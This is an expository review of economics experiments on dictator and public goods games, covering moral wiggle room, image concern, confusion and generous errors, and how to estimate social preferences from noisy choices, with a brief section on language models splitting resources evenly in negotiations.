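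In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original experiment, Larson and Capra (2009) worried that having to click a button to see the recipient's payoffs might have discouraged dictators from looking. Clicking took effort and delayed the dictators' payment, and because not clicking was the default, they could have stayed ignorant by doing nothing. Larson and Capra replaced the button with two folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them, and every dictator had to open one. They also made the experiment double-blind, meaning that even the experimenters couldn't learn what each dictator chose. Dictators took their own money from an envelope and dropped the recipient's share in a box.

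When the payoffs were visible, 78% of dictators chose the fair option, compared with 22% when they could avoid seeing the payoffs, and 53% chose not to see them. But there were only 54 participants, half of them recipients, and the percentages fit nine dictators in each of the two groups, with seven choosing fairly in the first and two in the second. On those counts, a one-sided test gives the reported p-value of 0.028, and a two-sided test gives about 0.057.

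*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides much stronger evidence, from 213 participants who each made the choice with the payoffs visible and again with them hidden. The table shows the share who took the selfish option when interests conflicted.

| Experiment | Payoffs visible | Payoffs hidden at first |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 27% | 63% |
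| Larson and Capra | 22% | 78% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |

When Ahumada and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsamples the same size as the original experiment's sample, the average p-value was 0.08. The original experiment was therefore too small to reliably detect even an effect of this size, though the effect has replicated.

The recipient in the replication was a local children's hospital, which makes the experiment less informative about equality. A student who gives up $1 so that a hospital gets $5 instead of $1 is unlikely to be trying to end up with the same amount as the hospital. The replication does show that people use ignorance as an excuse not to give, whatever motivates them when they do give.

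Ahumada and colleagues tested two other excuses. Participants valued a risky donation about 5 percentage points less when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was a certain donation, as if the risk were a reason not to donate. In another task, participants who could take up to eight tokens from a partner, instead of two, were 22.5 percentage points more likely to believe that the partner had acted corruptly, although the number they could take did not affect what the partner had done. But people who used one excuse were no more likely to use another. Either excuse-seeking isn't a general trait, or, as Ahumada and colleagues suggest, people can use only a limited number of excuses in front of the same experimenter.

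### Removing the audience

The experimenter is the easiest of a dictator's possible audiences to remove. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) did so in the first double-blind dictator games, which produced far more selfish offers than any of their other treatments. In the version they published in 1994, 64% of dictators gave nothing, compared with 21% in the ordinary $10 game run by Forsythe and colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity depends mostly on expectations and is not an independent taste for equity.

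Later results don't fit this conclusion well. Bolton, Katok and Zwick found no effect of anonymity in their own dictator games. When dictators could see the payoffs, those in Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment shared as often as those in Dana and colleagues' ordinary one. The price of sharing may explain part of the difference. Hoffman and colleagues' dictators had to give up $5 to give half, whereas Larson and Capra's gave up $1 to give the recipient $4 more. An elaborate procedure for hiding choices may also make participants think the experimenter expects them to do something they would want to hide.

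Even in a double-blind game, a recipient who gets nothing knows that somebody chose to leave her with nothing. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators keep the recipient from knowing this. After dictators had decided how to divide $10, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave the game. If they accepted, the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third accepted. They ended with (9, 0) when they could have had (10, 0) or (9, 1), which is not the best choice under any of the objectives defined over payoffs.

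They then ran a private version, in which any gift was an unexplained addition to the recipient's payment for another task. Only one of 24 dictators paid to leave. People were apparently paying to avoid disappointing someone who knew about the choice, and when nobody would know, there was nothing to pay for. The private version is also evidence against guilt as the main reason for leaving, since a dictator who simply dreaded the decision could have escaped it for $1 there too. (Leaving may not relieve guilt, though, if she still knows that the recipient got nothing because of her.)

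Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber found a similar pattern when people could pay a small fee to opt out before playing. The share who gave something fell from 61% to 23%, and that 23% gave even though they could have opted out.

### A model of looking fair

Economists model a concern for appearances by making the dictator's utility depend on what the recipient will infer about the dictator. Suppose each dictator can either keep $10 or split it evenly. Half the dictators want an even split for its own sake. The rest want money, but they also want the recipient to think they are fair-minded. It is worth $12 to them if the recipient is certain they are fair-minded, $6 if the recipient thinks it 50% likely, and so on in proportion.

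If everybody splits, a recipient who gets $5 learns nothing about her dictator, so she still puts the chance that he is fair-minded at 50%. Splitting is then worth 5 + 6 = 11 to an image-conscious dictator, while keeping the money is worth only 10 because it would reveal that he isn't fair-minded. Everybody therefore splits, and the data are identical to those from a population that cares only about equality.

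Now suppose a computer overrides half of the dictators at random and gives the recipient nothing. If all the other dictators still split, a recipient who got nothing would blame the computer, and an image-conscious dictator could keep $10 without hurting his reputation. Some image-conscious dictators therefore start to keep the money, while the fair-minded ones go on splitting. As more keep it, recipients who get nothing become more suspicious, and the incentive to keep shrinks. The two options are equally attractive to image-conscious dictators when 72% of them keep the money. A recipient of $5 then thinks her dictator is fair-minded with probability 78%, and a recipient of nothing with probability 37%, so splitting is worth 5 + 0.78 × 12 and keeping is worth 10 + 0.37 × 12, or about 14.4 in each case.

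James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim published a richer model of this kind in 2009 and tested it with $20 dictator games. Dictators met their recipients before deciding, which should have made appearances matter more. The experiment randomly replaced some dictators' decisions with a fixed gift, with a known probability, and recipients couldn't tell whether the dictator had chosen the amount. As the probability rose, fewer dictators split the money evenly and more chose exactly the fixed amount, both when it was $0 and when it was $1.

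The $1 condition is the most informative, because a dictator who cares only about payoffs has no reason to prefer giving $1 just because a random device might also give $1. A wish to compensate unlucky recipients cannot explain the result either, since it would lead dictators to give more as the risk of a low gift increased.

Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner looked for the same kind of hiding among 701 members of the public, who played through a German newspaper's website. A dictator had either €1,000 or €3,000 to divide. As Spiekermann describes it, an unscrupulous dictator with €3,000 could give €500 and pass it off as half of the smaller sum. Among dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when recipients would not learn the true sum, compared with 2.6% when they would. The difference shows that some people do this, but only about one in twenty dictators in this game.

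### Changing what counts as fair

Experimenters can change behaviour by adding an option to the menu, without hiding anything. In John List's experiment, adding the option to take $1 cut giving sharply, even though few dictators used it. When he let dictators take up to $5, only about 10% gave anything, and dictators took about $2.50 on average. Nicholas Bardsley reported in 2008 that options to take money also reduced giving in his experiments, and suggested that much dictator giving might be an artefact of how experimenters set up the game.

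Concern for appearances explains this easily. On the original menu, giving nothing is the meanest choice a dictator has, but once she can take money, leaving the recipient's money alone looks restrained. The new menu may also change what people sincerely think is fair, however. When both players in List's experiment had earned their money, about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. Todd Cherry and colleagues found in 2002 that giving almost disappeared when dictators had earned the money by answering quiz questions. A dictator who believes that people should keep what they earn could give away half of a windfall but none of her earnings, even if she doesn't care how she looks.

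In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to measure such beliefs separately from behaviour. They described a dictator game to people who weren't playing it and asked how socially appropriate each possible action was. They paid raters for matching the most common answer, so a rater did best by reporting what she thought others would say, whatever her own opinion. The ratings supply N(a) in the formula above, and researchers can then estimate γ from the choices of other people who play the game.

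They used this method to compare two games with the same possible final allocations. In the first, the dictator started with all $10. In the second, each player started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. Raters judged taking the recipient's $5 to be worse than giving her none of the $10, and dictators left recipients with more in the second game. A utility function that includes the ratings can explain the difference.

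Human and Capraro (2020), in *The effect of nudging personal and injunctive norms*, describe this evidence as correlational. People may rate an action as appropriate because they like its outcome, so the rating would predict their choices without causing them. Arthur Schram and Gary Charness had tested for causation by telling dictators what others thought was right. According to Human and Capraro, this affected choices only when the choices were public, which suggests that people followed the norm to keep up appearances.

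Human and Capraro's own experiments found that moral labels and information about other people's moral views affected private choices. One participant in each game chose between (13, 13, 13) and (13, 23, 13), so choosing equality left her own payoff unchanged but reduced another player's by 10. With neutral labels, 39.4% chose equality, compared with 61.1% when the experimenters labelled the equal option "Fair" and the other "Unfair". A second experiment kept the labels neutral but told participants that nine out of ten earlier players thought equal payoffs were morally right, which had about as large an effect as the labels.

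The payoffs were the same under both sets of labels, so at least 22% of participants based their choice on something other than the payoffs. An analyst who saw only the 61.1% figure would overestimate how many people care about inequality for its own sake. The 39.4% figure might be an underestimate if the neutral labels led some participants to overlook that the choice involved fairness.

### What a fall in giving means

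Dana and colleagues concluded that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and called the preference for fairness "illusory". Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, had already proposed a model that fits this interpretation, in which a person's real goal is her own interest and morality is an internal constraint on pursuing it. Somebody who values the recipient's welfare wants to know how her choice will affect it, whereas somebody who is only constrained wants to avoid evidence that would make the constraint bind, and will interpret the evidence she has in her own favour.

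Kai Spiekermann and Arne Weiss offered another explanation. Some people may think that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. They would then follow the same norm when they share in the baseline and when they take the $6 in the hidden version, and their preference for fairness would not be an illusion. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues point out that the two explanations are separate, because a dictator can become harder to hold accountable without any change in the norm. They treat image, perceived norms and anticipated guilt as mechanisms to be measured separately.

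One way to choose between the explanations is to ask people to divide money in which they have no stake. James Konow did this in 2000 with pairs whose members had stuffed the same number of envelopes but received different, arbitrary rates of pay. Dictators, who always had the higher rate, kept 59% of the joint earnings on average. When Konow then asked the dictators to divide money between two strangers in the same positions, they still favoured the better-paid one. A control group that had never been dictators divided the strangers' money equally. The dictators had apparently convinced themselves of a norm that suited them, as Rabin's model predicts.

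Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found a similar bias in an ultimatum game whose proposers could offer an even split, offer an $8–$2 split, or toss a coin between the two. Among proposers, 81% considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Neither experiment shows why some dictators leave the recipient's payoff hidden. To find out, an experimenter could use Krupka and Weber's method and pay uninvolved raters to say how appropriate that choice is. If the raters found it acceptable, those dictators were probably following a norm, and if they condemned it, the dictators were probably making excuses.

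Neither concern for appearances nor felt obligation accounts for everyone. Ahumada and colleagues sorted 101 participants by their choices and found 49 who took the selfish option only when they had an excuse, 17 who always took it, and 35 who sought out the information and then gave. These 35 behaved like people who care about the recipient's payoff, but people with a conscience strict enough to make them feel guilty about not looking would do the same.

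The 49 may care about the recipient too. Suppose a dictator has β = 0.15 and values looking fair at 50 cents. In the baseline, (6, 1) is worth 5.25 to her and (5, 5) is worth 5 plus the 50 cents, so she shares. When the payoff is hidden and she can look fair without sharing, she has no reason to click, because on payoffs alone she prefers (6, 1). Her behaviour then matches that of someone who cares only about appearances. But if option A paid her $5.50 instead of $6, (5.50, 1) would be worth only about 4.83, and she would click and share even without an audience, which a dictator with β = 0 would not do. The experiments with hidden payoffs measured how many people stopped sharing at a single cost, $1, and the size of that group is only weak evidence of how strongly its members care.

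Varying the price in both versions would measure this. *Wigglers and the Willing* uses a related design, in which each participant makes a series of choices that locates the point where she switches from one option to the other. She does this when dividing money between herself and another person, when dividing it between two others, and when she has plausible deniability. The design measures how far her switching point moves once she has an excuse. A participant whose point moves all the way to the selfish one was sharing for appearances or out of obligation, while one whose point moves only part of the way still has some reason to share.

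## Ruling out mistakes and default equal splits

A dictator may give money by mistake, even when she has no audience to impress, no veto to fear and no norm to follow. In most allocation games, the selfish choice is to give nothing, and nobody can give less than that, so any mistake by a selfish player looks like a gift.

Suppose a selfish dictator with $10 gives nothing four times out of five, and otherwise makes a mistake and gives a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Her random gifts average $5, so her gifts average $1 overall, and she gives something in about 18% of games. The same mistakes would make a dictator who wanted to give all $10 look less generous, because her gifts would average $9.

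Random picks alone are a poor explanation of what dictators do. In Engel's meta-analysis, 64% of dictators gave something. To reach that share by accident, selfish dictators would have to pick at random 70% of the time. Their gifts would then average 35% of the money, compared with the 28% Engel found. Only about 6% would give exactly half, compared with 20% in the $10 game run by Forsythe and colleagues. But not all mistakes are random. Players may misread the rules in the same way, or split the money evenly because they can't work out what else to do.

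### Playing with computers

Most of the evidence on misunderstanding comes from public goods games, whose rules are harder to follow than a dictator game's. In a common version, each of four players starts with 20 units and can contribute any number of them to a shared pool. Every unit in the pool pays each player 0.4 units, so a player loses 0.6 units on each unit they contribute and earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

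Many people nevertheless say they would contribute more if the others did. Economists call them conditional cooperators and often attribute their behaviour to a concern for fairness. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can produce this behaviour. A player who contributes one unit less than everyone else finishes one unit ahead of each of them, and closing that gap costs her 0.6, so she matches the others if her β is above 0.6. But if her partners are computers that earn nothing, there is no gap to close, and she should contribute nothing whatever her β.

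In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers as well as with other people. Players fell into the same types in both cases. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about 50% of those playing with computers were conditional cooperators, both in this experiment and in an earlier one by Ferraro and Vossler. Players' behaviour with computers was correlated with their behaviour with people, and those who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that choices in these experiments do not necessarily reveal motives.

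When a player's partners are computers, only she can benefit from her contributions. Those contributions can't come from altruism or inequality aversion towards other players, but they may still come from a habit of cooperating. Contributing to computers also doesn't show that she contributes to people only by mistake. A player with β = 0.8 who misunderstands the rules might contribute in both games. If someone explained the rules to her, she would stop contributing to the computers but keep matching other people's contributions.

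### Learning from earnings or from other players

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually start high and then fall. Conditional cooperators might be giving up on partners who contribute less than they expected, or confused players might be learning that contributing lowers their own earnings. Most experiments show players both their own earnings and the others' contributions, so either explanation could account for the decline.

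*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment that separated feedback about contributions from feedback about earnings. In Lausanne, 616 participants played nine rounds in 154 groups of four. After each round, players in 53 groups saw only what their group's members had contributed, those in 40 saw only their own earnings, those in another 40 saw both, and those in 21 saw neither. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among players who saw only their earnings than among those who saw only contributions (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7).

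A player who understood the payoff rule could learn much the same from either kind of feedback. If she contributed 10 of her 20 units and finished the round with 26, she could work out that the others had contributed a total of 30. The faster decline therefore suggests that many players hadn't understood the rule. Alternatively, seeing their earnings may have kept players' minds on money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers before the nine rounds and another afterwards, which helps distinguish these explanations. A selfish player who had understood all along would have given the computers nothing both times.

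An experimenter can also hide the game from its players. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) reports an experiment in which players put virtual coins into a "black box" that paid uncertain returns, not knowing that they were playing a public goods game with one another. Their contributions began at about 40–50% of their coins and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth round, much like contributions in the ordinary game.

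Players in the black box can't be trying to treat each other fairly, so trial and error can produce the decline without social motives. It may not be the cause in the ordinary game, where players have read the payoff rule, and Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that the similarity between the two games' results doesn't confirm this explanation. When players in the ordinary game could see the others' contributions but not their payoffs, they responded to what the others contributed.

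Burton-Chellew and West then replaced the hidden people with computers that contributed at random, and found no significant difference in how quickly players learned. In groups of three with a return of 0.4 per coin, players put in 4.7 of their 20 coins in the last round with hidden computers and 3.0 with hidden people. Learning was much harder at a return of 0.8, because each coin contributed cost the player only 0.2 coins and the other players' choices affected earnings far more. Players were still putting in 9.4 coins after 16 rounds with computers, while a separate group who played 40 rounds finished at 6.2. An experimenter who stopped after 16 rounds could easily have mistaken slow learning for a stable willingness to give.

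In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published experiments and found the same pattern, with contributions falling more slowly when groups or returns were large. Altruism can't explain why contributions in the black box also fall more slowly under those conditions, though it could explain the published results, since altruists have more reason to keep contributing when each unit does the others more good.

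When the return is above 1, contributing everything is best for both the player and the group, so mistakes look like meanness rather than generosity. Many people still hold money back at first and contribute somewhat more as they gain experience. Burton-Chellew and West consider this hard to explain by any rational social preference, but inequality aversion can explain some of it. If the return is 1.2, each unit a player contributes earns her a net 0.2 but puts her one unit further behind anyone who contributes less. A Fehr-Schmidt player with α above 0.2 will therefore hold back if she expects the others to.

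### The compulsory quiz

If misunderstanding causes cooperation, explaining the game should reduce cooperation. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies maximized their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on contributions, and they concluded that confusion was unlikely to explain cooperation. But the result could be the same if players ignored the explanation or didn't understand it.

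*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments based on the 2016 experiment with computers. Players had to answer ten questions about the incentives correctly before they could continue. Afterwards, only 2.5% of players in one experiment and 4% in the other misunderstood the game by the paper's measure. Players contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues attributed the contributions in games with computers mainly to social norms, and argued that choices do reveal motives.

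The low rates of misunderstanding depend on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They asked how much a player should contribute to maximize her own benefit if the others contributed 30 units. The 2016 question was whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of players in the second experiment got the 2016 question wrong, even after passing the quiz. They argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. A player might correctly answer zero to Wang and colleagues' question and still believe, for example, that her contribution can influence what the others do in the same round.

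Wang and colleagues considered the older question not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. It is more abstract than their own question, and some players may have misunderstood it. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's version, players choose from "No", "Yes", "Sometimes" and "Do not know", and only "No" is correct. If Wang and colleagues offered the same four answers, players guessing at random would have failed 75% of the time. But Wang and colleagues' own question tests only one case, so a player who remembers from the quiz that the answer is zero can pass without knowing why, or whether it would still be zero if the others contributed 60.

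Wang and colleagues also found no significant relationship between failing the older question and a player's type. Strømland and colleagues reply that a sample of 72 was too small to detect one. They cite an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues with 2,042 participants. About 40% failed a question similar to the newer one despite passing a quiz, and they behaved differently from the rest.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues credited their longer quiz for the low level of confusion without testing a shorter one. They also point to players' large contributions to computers. The wording of a game can also affect how well people understand it. In the experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues, confusion changed when the game involved taking from the pool instead of giving to it. Ferraro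 and Vossler found that people contributed less to computers when the experimenters called contributions "donations" than when they called them "investments", a word that suggests a profit.

In their reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued that researchers should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. The two sides' results conflict less than their titles do. Players contributed more with human partners than with computers, which shows that some of them respond to having human partners, but they also contributed with computers, when nobody else benefited. Neither result shows how much of an individual's contribution to people is a mistake.

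Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, report results that are hard for both sides to explain. They asked 716 people in Britain and Austria to decide once how much to contribute, with a return of either 0.4 or 0.8. An altruist who values each other player's money *a* times as much as their own contributes everything if *a* is above 0.5 at the lower return, or above 0.083 at the higher one. Everyone between those values should switch from giving nothing to giving everything when the return doubles. Yet contributions averaged 40–50% at both returns. When players started with equal amounts, doubling the return changed contributions by −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0).

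Players who misunderstood the game or followed a rule such as "contribute about half" might behave this way. Altruists would do so only if few of them had weights in that range. The result may not apply to simpler choices, though. Other researchers have found that cooperation rises with its benefits in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, where players have only two options.

### Generous slips

People can also make generous mistakes when they understand the rules perfectly. In *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) scanned the brains of 51 men while each made 180 choices between a proposed allocation and $50 each for himself and a partner. Every proposal gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. The men chose generously 21% of the time on average, with individual rates from 0% to 61%.

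Hutcherson and colleagues modelled each choice as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence about which option was better. The men in the study gave much more weight to their own money than to their partner's, so the model predicts that their mistakes will more often be too generous than too selfish. Suppose a man prefers the selfish option in 90 choices out of 100 and the generous one in the other 10, and picks the wrong option 15% of the time. He makes 13.5 generous choices by mistake and 8.5 on purpose. An observer sees him choose generously 22% of the time, but 61% of his generous choices are mistakes.

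To test for mistakes, the experimenters told the men that a computer would reverse 40% of their choices. The men still had reason to choose the option they preferred, because choosing it made it more likely. A man who had been generous by mistake should welcome a reversal. Hutcherson and colleagues report that reward signals in the brain supported the model's prediction. But a reversal also gives more money to a man who meant to be generous, so a reward response after a single choice wouldn't show that he regretted it.

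### When half is the easy answer

A mistake can also be deliberate in a sense, as when a player finds a problem too hard and settles for an even split. An experimenter can test for this by making negotiations with several stages harder to think through.

In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, in which three players divided a prize by majority vote. In the one-round game, if the proposal failed, the proposer and one other player each got 5% of the prize and the third got 90%. A proposer needs only one other vote, so a selfish proposer should offer about 5% to the other player who would get 5% if the proposal failed, and nothing to the third.

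The two-round game had the same fallback payoffs, but a different player could make a second proposal if the first failed. This puts the player with the 90% fallback in the weakest position. The second proposer could win the first proposer's vote by offering 5% and give the high-fallback player nothing, so the high-fallback player should accept almost any offer in the first round. In the three-round game, everyone's fallback was zero, and players learned one round in advance who would propose next. In theory, the first proposer can again keep the whole prize.

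As the games got longer, players who reached agreement more often split the prize evenly, either between two of them or among all three. The table shows the share of accepted first proposals that were even splits, once players had gained experience. The two-round figures are approximate.

| University | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| UCI | 13% | 48% | 81% |

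The three-round game also had equal fallback payoffs, which could have made an even split seem more natural. But this can't explain the large increase in even splits at UCI between the one-round and two-round games, which had the same fallback payoffs and the same players. Among Caltech students, who score higher on standardized mathematics tests, the share of even splits hardly changed until the third round was added. Agranov and colleagues conclude that complexity encouraged even splits, and that social motives alone can't account for the increase. About half of UCI's even splits in the three-round game, and most of Caltech's, left the third player with nothing.

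An even split wasn't necessarily a mistake for the proposer. In the one-round game, voters showed no sign of caring whether a proposal was fair, but in the three-round game, voters at both universities did. Proposers who offered half to one other player were therefore close to maximizing their own payoffs.

Even a selfish proposer who has no idea what others will accept may arrive at half. Suppose she offers a share s to one player and thinks he is equally likely to demand any share from zero up to some maximum of at least half. The chance that he accepts is then proportional to s, up to that maximum. If she expects a share d when her offer fails, her gain from making the offer is proportional to

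s(1 − s − d)

which is highest at s = (1 − d)/2. She offers half if she expects nothing after a refusal, and 40% if she expects 20%. Equality in this case is a byproduct of her uncertainty.

Language models also split things evenly when a better division is available. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of models negotiating over shared resources such as wood and stone. Each model had private projects that turned particular mixes of resources into points, and both models scored nothing if their combined requests for a resource exceeded the supply. The experiment covered 720 four-round games, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

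In 12.5% of rounds, both models asked for the same quantity of a shared resource. The rate ranged from 10.7% for GPT-5 mini to 15.9% for Claude. In 48.8% of these equal splits, the joint score was below the best possible, which Yao and colleagues call "perfunctory fairness". They attribute it to models taking a socially acceptable shortcut instead of finding out what each one needs. It is less likely that the models couldn't solve the problem, since each had solved every scenario on its own when it had full information.

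The 48.8% figure is weak evidence that equal splits do any harm, because models missed the best joint score in about 48% of all rounds. That overall rate comes from averaging the rates that Yao and colleagues report for each pairing and level of conflict.

Showing both models each other's projects before they negotiated was a better test. In 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini, perfunctory fairness fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, as we would expect if the models had been splitting evenly for lack of information. But the models reached the best joint score no more often than before, and they became more likely to repeat a poor division they had already agreed on. The result also doesn't rule out that the models wanted equal scores. When projects differ, equal quantities of wood rarely produce equal points, so a model that wanted equal scores would also abandon equal quantities once it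 could see both projects.

### Designing around mistakes

The simplest way to guard against random errors is to move the selfish choice away from the end of the range of options. Suppose a dictator picks a number g from 0 to 10, which gives the recipient g dollars and the dictator 10 − (g − 5)²/4. A selfish dictator picks 5, and if she sometimes picks at random, her average is still 5. A dictator who values the recipient's money half as much as her own picks 6, and picking at random one time in five lowers her average only to 5.8. An average above 5 is evidence of a motive for giving, provided errors are equally likely in both directions. The statistical models of error in a later section relax that assumption.

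Comprehension questions should test whether players know which contribution earns them the most in several cases, such as when the others contribute 0, 30 or 60 units, and which is best for the group. Paying for correct answers gives players a reason to think. Players may learn the answers from a long quiz without learning the reasoning, or infer that the experimenter considers the selfish choice correct, so some players should take it only after the game. Excluding everyone who fails changes who is in the sample, so it is safer to report results both with and without them.

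Computer partners are most useful when the same person also plays with people. Half the participants should start with each type of partner. Repetition can show whether contributions to the computers disappear with experience, but players need to see their own earnings after each round, and the experiment must continue until behaviour stops changing. If the computers' contributions neither depend on the player's choices nor decline over time, disappointment with partners can't explain a fall in the player's contributions. Repetition helps only when there is something to learn, and a dictator who gives half already knows the result will be (5, 5).

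Time limits are harder to interpret. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) tested earlier findings that people contribute more when they have to decide quickly, which other researchers had taken as evidence of a cooperative instinct. Haste could also cause more errors, which would raise contributions when the selfish choice is to give nothing. They therefore varied whether the partners were people or computers contributing at random. If time pressure raises contributions equally with both kinds of partner, concern for other people is a poor explanation. Slow decisions don't necessarily show that someone is struggling to control a selfish impulse either. Hutcherson and colleagues' model predicts that generous choices take longer on average (about 2.27 seconds, compared with 2.07) without assuming any such struggle.

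An experimenter can test whether an even split is a default by simplifying the problem without changing the possible payoffs, or by setting payoffs so that equal quantities earn unequal points. Suppose two agents share 12 units of wood, and one earns 5 points per unit while the other earns 2.5. Splitting the wood evenly gives them 30 and 15 points. Giving 4 units to the more productive agent and 8 to the other gives them 20 points each, and giving all the wood to the more productive one produces the highest total, 60. If agents who know both rates still take 6 units each, they are not equalizing points or maximizing the total. They may be following a rule of splitting quantities equally, or they may have agreed on a compromise between those two goals.

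## Estimating the objective and testing it on new games

Even with good menus and careful controls, people don't always choose consistently. The same person may choose (5, 5) over (6, 1) twice and then choose (6, 1). A fixed ranking of the two allocations can explain this only if the person sometimes makes errors or is indifferent, so estimating an objective requires a rule for how often people choose the option they like less.

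### A likelihood by hand

Most researchers use the logit rule, the noisy-choice rule that Skalse and colleagues analysed. It sets the odds of choosing A over B at exp(λ[U(A) − U(B)]), where λ is the choice precision. When λ is 0, the chooser picks at random.

The table applies the rule to (5, 5) against (6, 1) at a precision of 1.

| Objective | U(5, 5) | U(6, 1) | Chance of one equal choice | Chance of three |
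|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 5 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| Fehr-Schmidt, β = 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Maximin | 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The last column is the likelihood of three equal choices in a row, the product of the three probabilities. Three equal choices favour inequality aversion over self-interest by about 35 to 1, but maximin over inequality aversion by only 1.4 to 1. An analyst who initially considered the three objectives equally likely would now put self-interest at 1%, inequality aversion at 41% and maximin at 57%.

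Repeating the same menu separates maximin from Fehr-Schmidt preferences only slowly. The analyst would need 33 equal choices in a row to favour maximin by 35 to 1. A single choice of (6, 9) over (5, 5) provides about as much evidence as twelve of those, because a maximin chooser makes it 73% of the time and a Fehr-Schmidt chooser with α = 0.8 only 20% of the time.

### Precision and the scale of utility

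These odds assume that every chooser has a precision of 1. If the Fehr-Schmidt chooser's precision is 2, she takes (5, 5) with probability 0.98, exactly like the maximin chooser with a precision of 1, so no number of choices from this menu can distinguish them. The evidence against self-interest also weakens if the selfish chooser's precision can be 0. She then takes (5, 5) three times in a row with probability 1/8, so those three choices favor even a perfectly precise inequality-averse chooser over her by only 8 to 1.

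More varied menus can distinguish the Fehr-Schmidt chooser from the maximin one, but not precision from the scale of utility, because the logit rule depends only on the product λU. A chooser with U = x and a precision of 1 behaves exactly like one with U = 2x and a precision of 1/2 on every menu. Analysts therefore fix the scale, for example by counting each dollar of the chooser's own money as one unit of utility.

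Two menus can be enough to estimate both β and λ. Suppose a chooser takes (5, 5) over (6, 1) 73% of the time and over (8, 1) 45% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and −0.2. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula and a logit choice rule, they should equal λ(5β − 1) and λ(7β − 3), and the only solution is β = 0.4 and λ = 1. With only the first menu, β = 0.3 and λ = 2 would fit just as well.

### Estimates from people

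People also have to infer one another's motives from choices that more than one motive could explain. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, modelled this inference with the same calculation. An observer starts with a probability for each pair of weights that a chooser might put on her own payoff and the other player's. After each choice, the observer multiplies each pair's probability by the logit probability of that choice under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

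In Stanley and colleagues' first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled choosers and predicted what each would do next. The choosers were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic, but several of them would often have made the same choice, so one choice seldom revealed a chooser's objective. The researchers scored each model of the students by adding up −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to a student's actual prediction, so lower scores are better. Their own model scored 5,811. They also tried more than 15,000 models in which observers sort choosers into three to six fixed types, and the best of those scored about 8,470. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored about 9,200, so even the best fixed-type model hardly improved on guessing. People's beliefs apparently changed gradually, at least when the choosers were computers that always followed their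 objectives.

Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions using a second experiment, in which 73 students chose allocations for one another and predicted one another's choices. They ranked the functions by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Adding a term for altruism improved the score by 433 points on average, while maximin and related forms made it 701 points worse. The best-scoring function had seven parameters: four weights, on the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead, and three exponents that let utility vary nonlinearly with the payoffs and gaps.

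The estimates of altruism from this experiment are harder to trust. The introduction puts the share of people with negative altruism at about 27%, but the results put it at 51% of choosers and call these people sadistic or spiteful. Part of the trouble may lie in the formula. Without the exponents, it is

U = vx + ay − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

One chooser might have v = 0.7, a = −0.1, α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, and another v = 0.5, a = 0.1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. Both score (6, 1) at 2.6 and (1, 6) at −0.9, and they give every other allocation the same score too, so the "spiteful" chooser and the "altruistic" one have the same objective. Only the exponents let an analyst tell altruism from a dislike of gaps, so whether a person is classed as altruistic or spiteful can depend on the curvature of the fitted functions. The students also met the same partners again and played for points, so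 some apparent spite may have been retaliation that cost no money.

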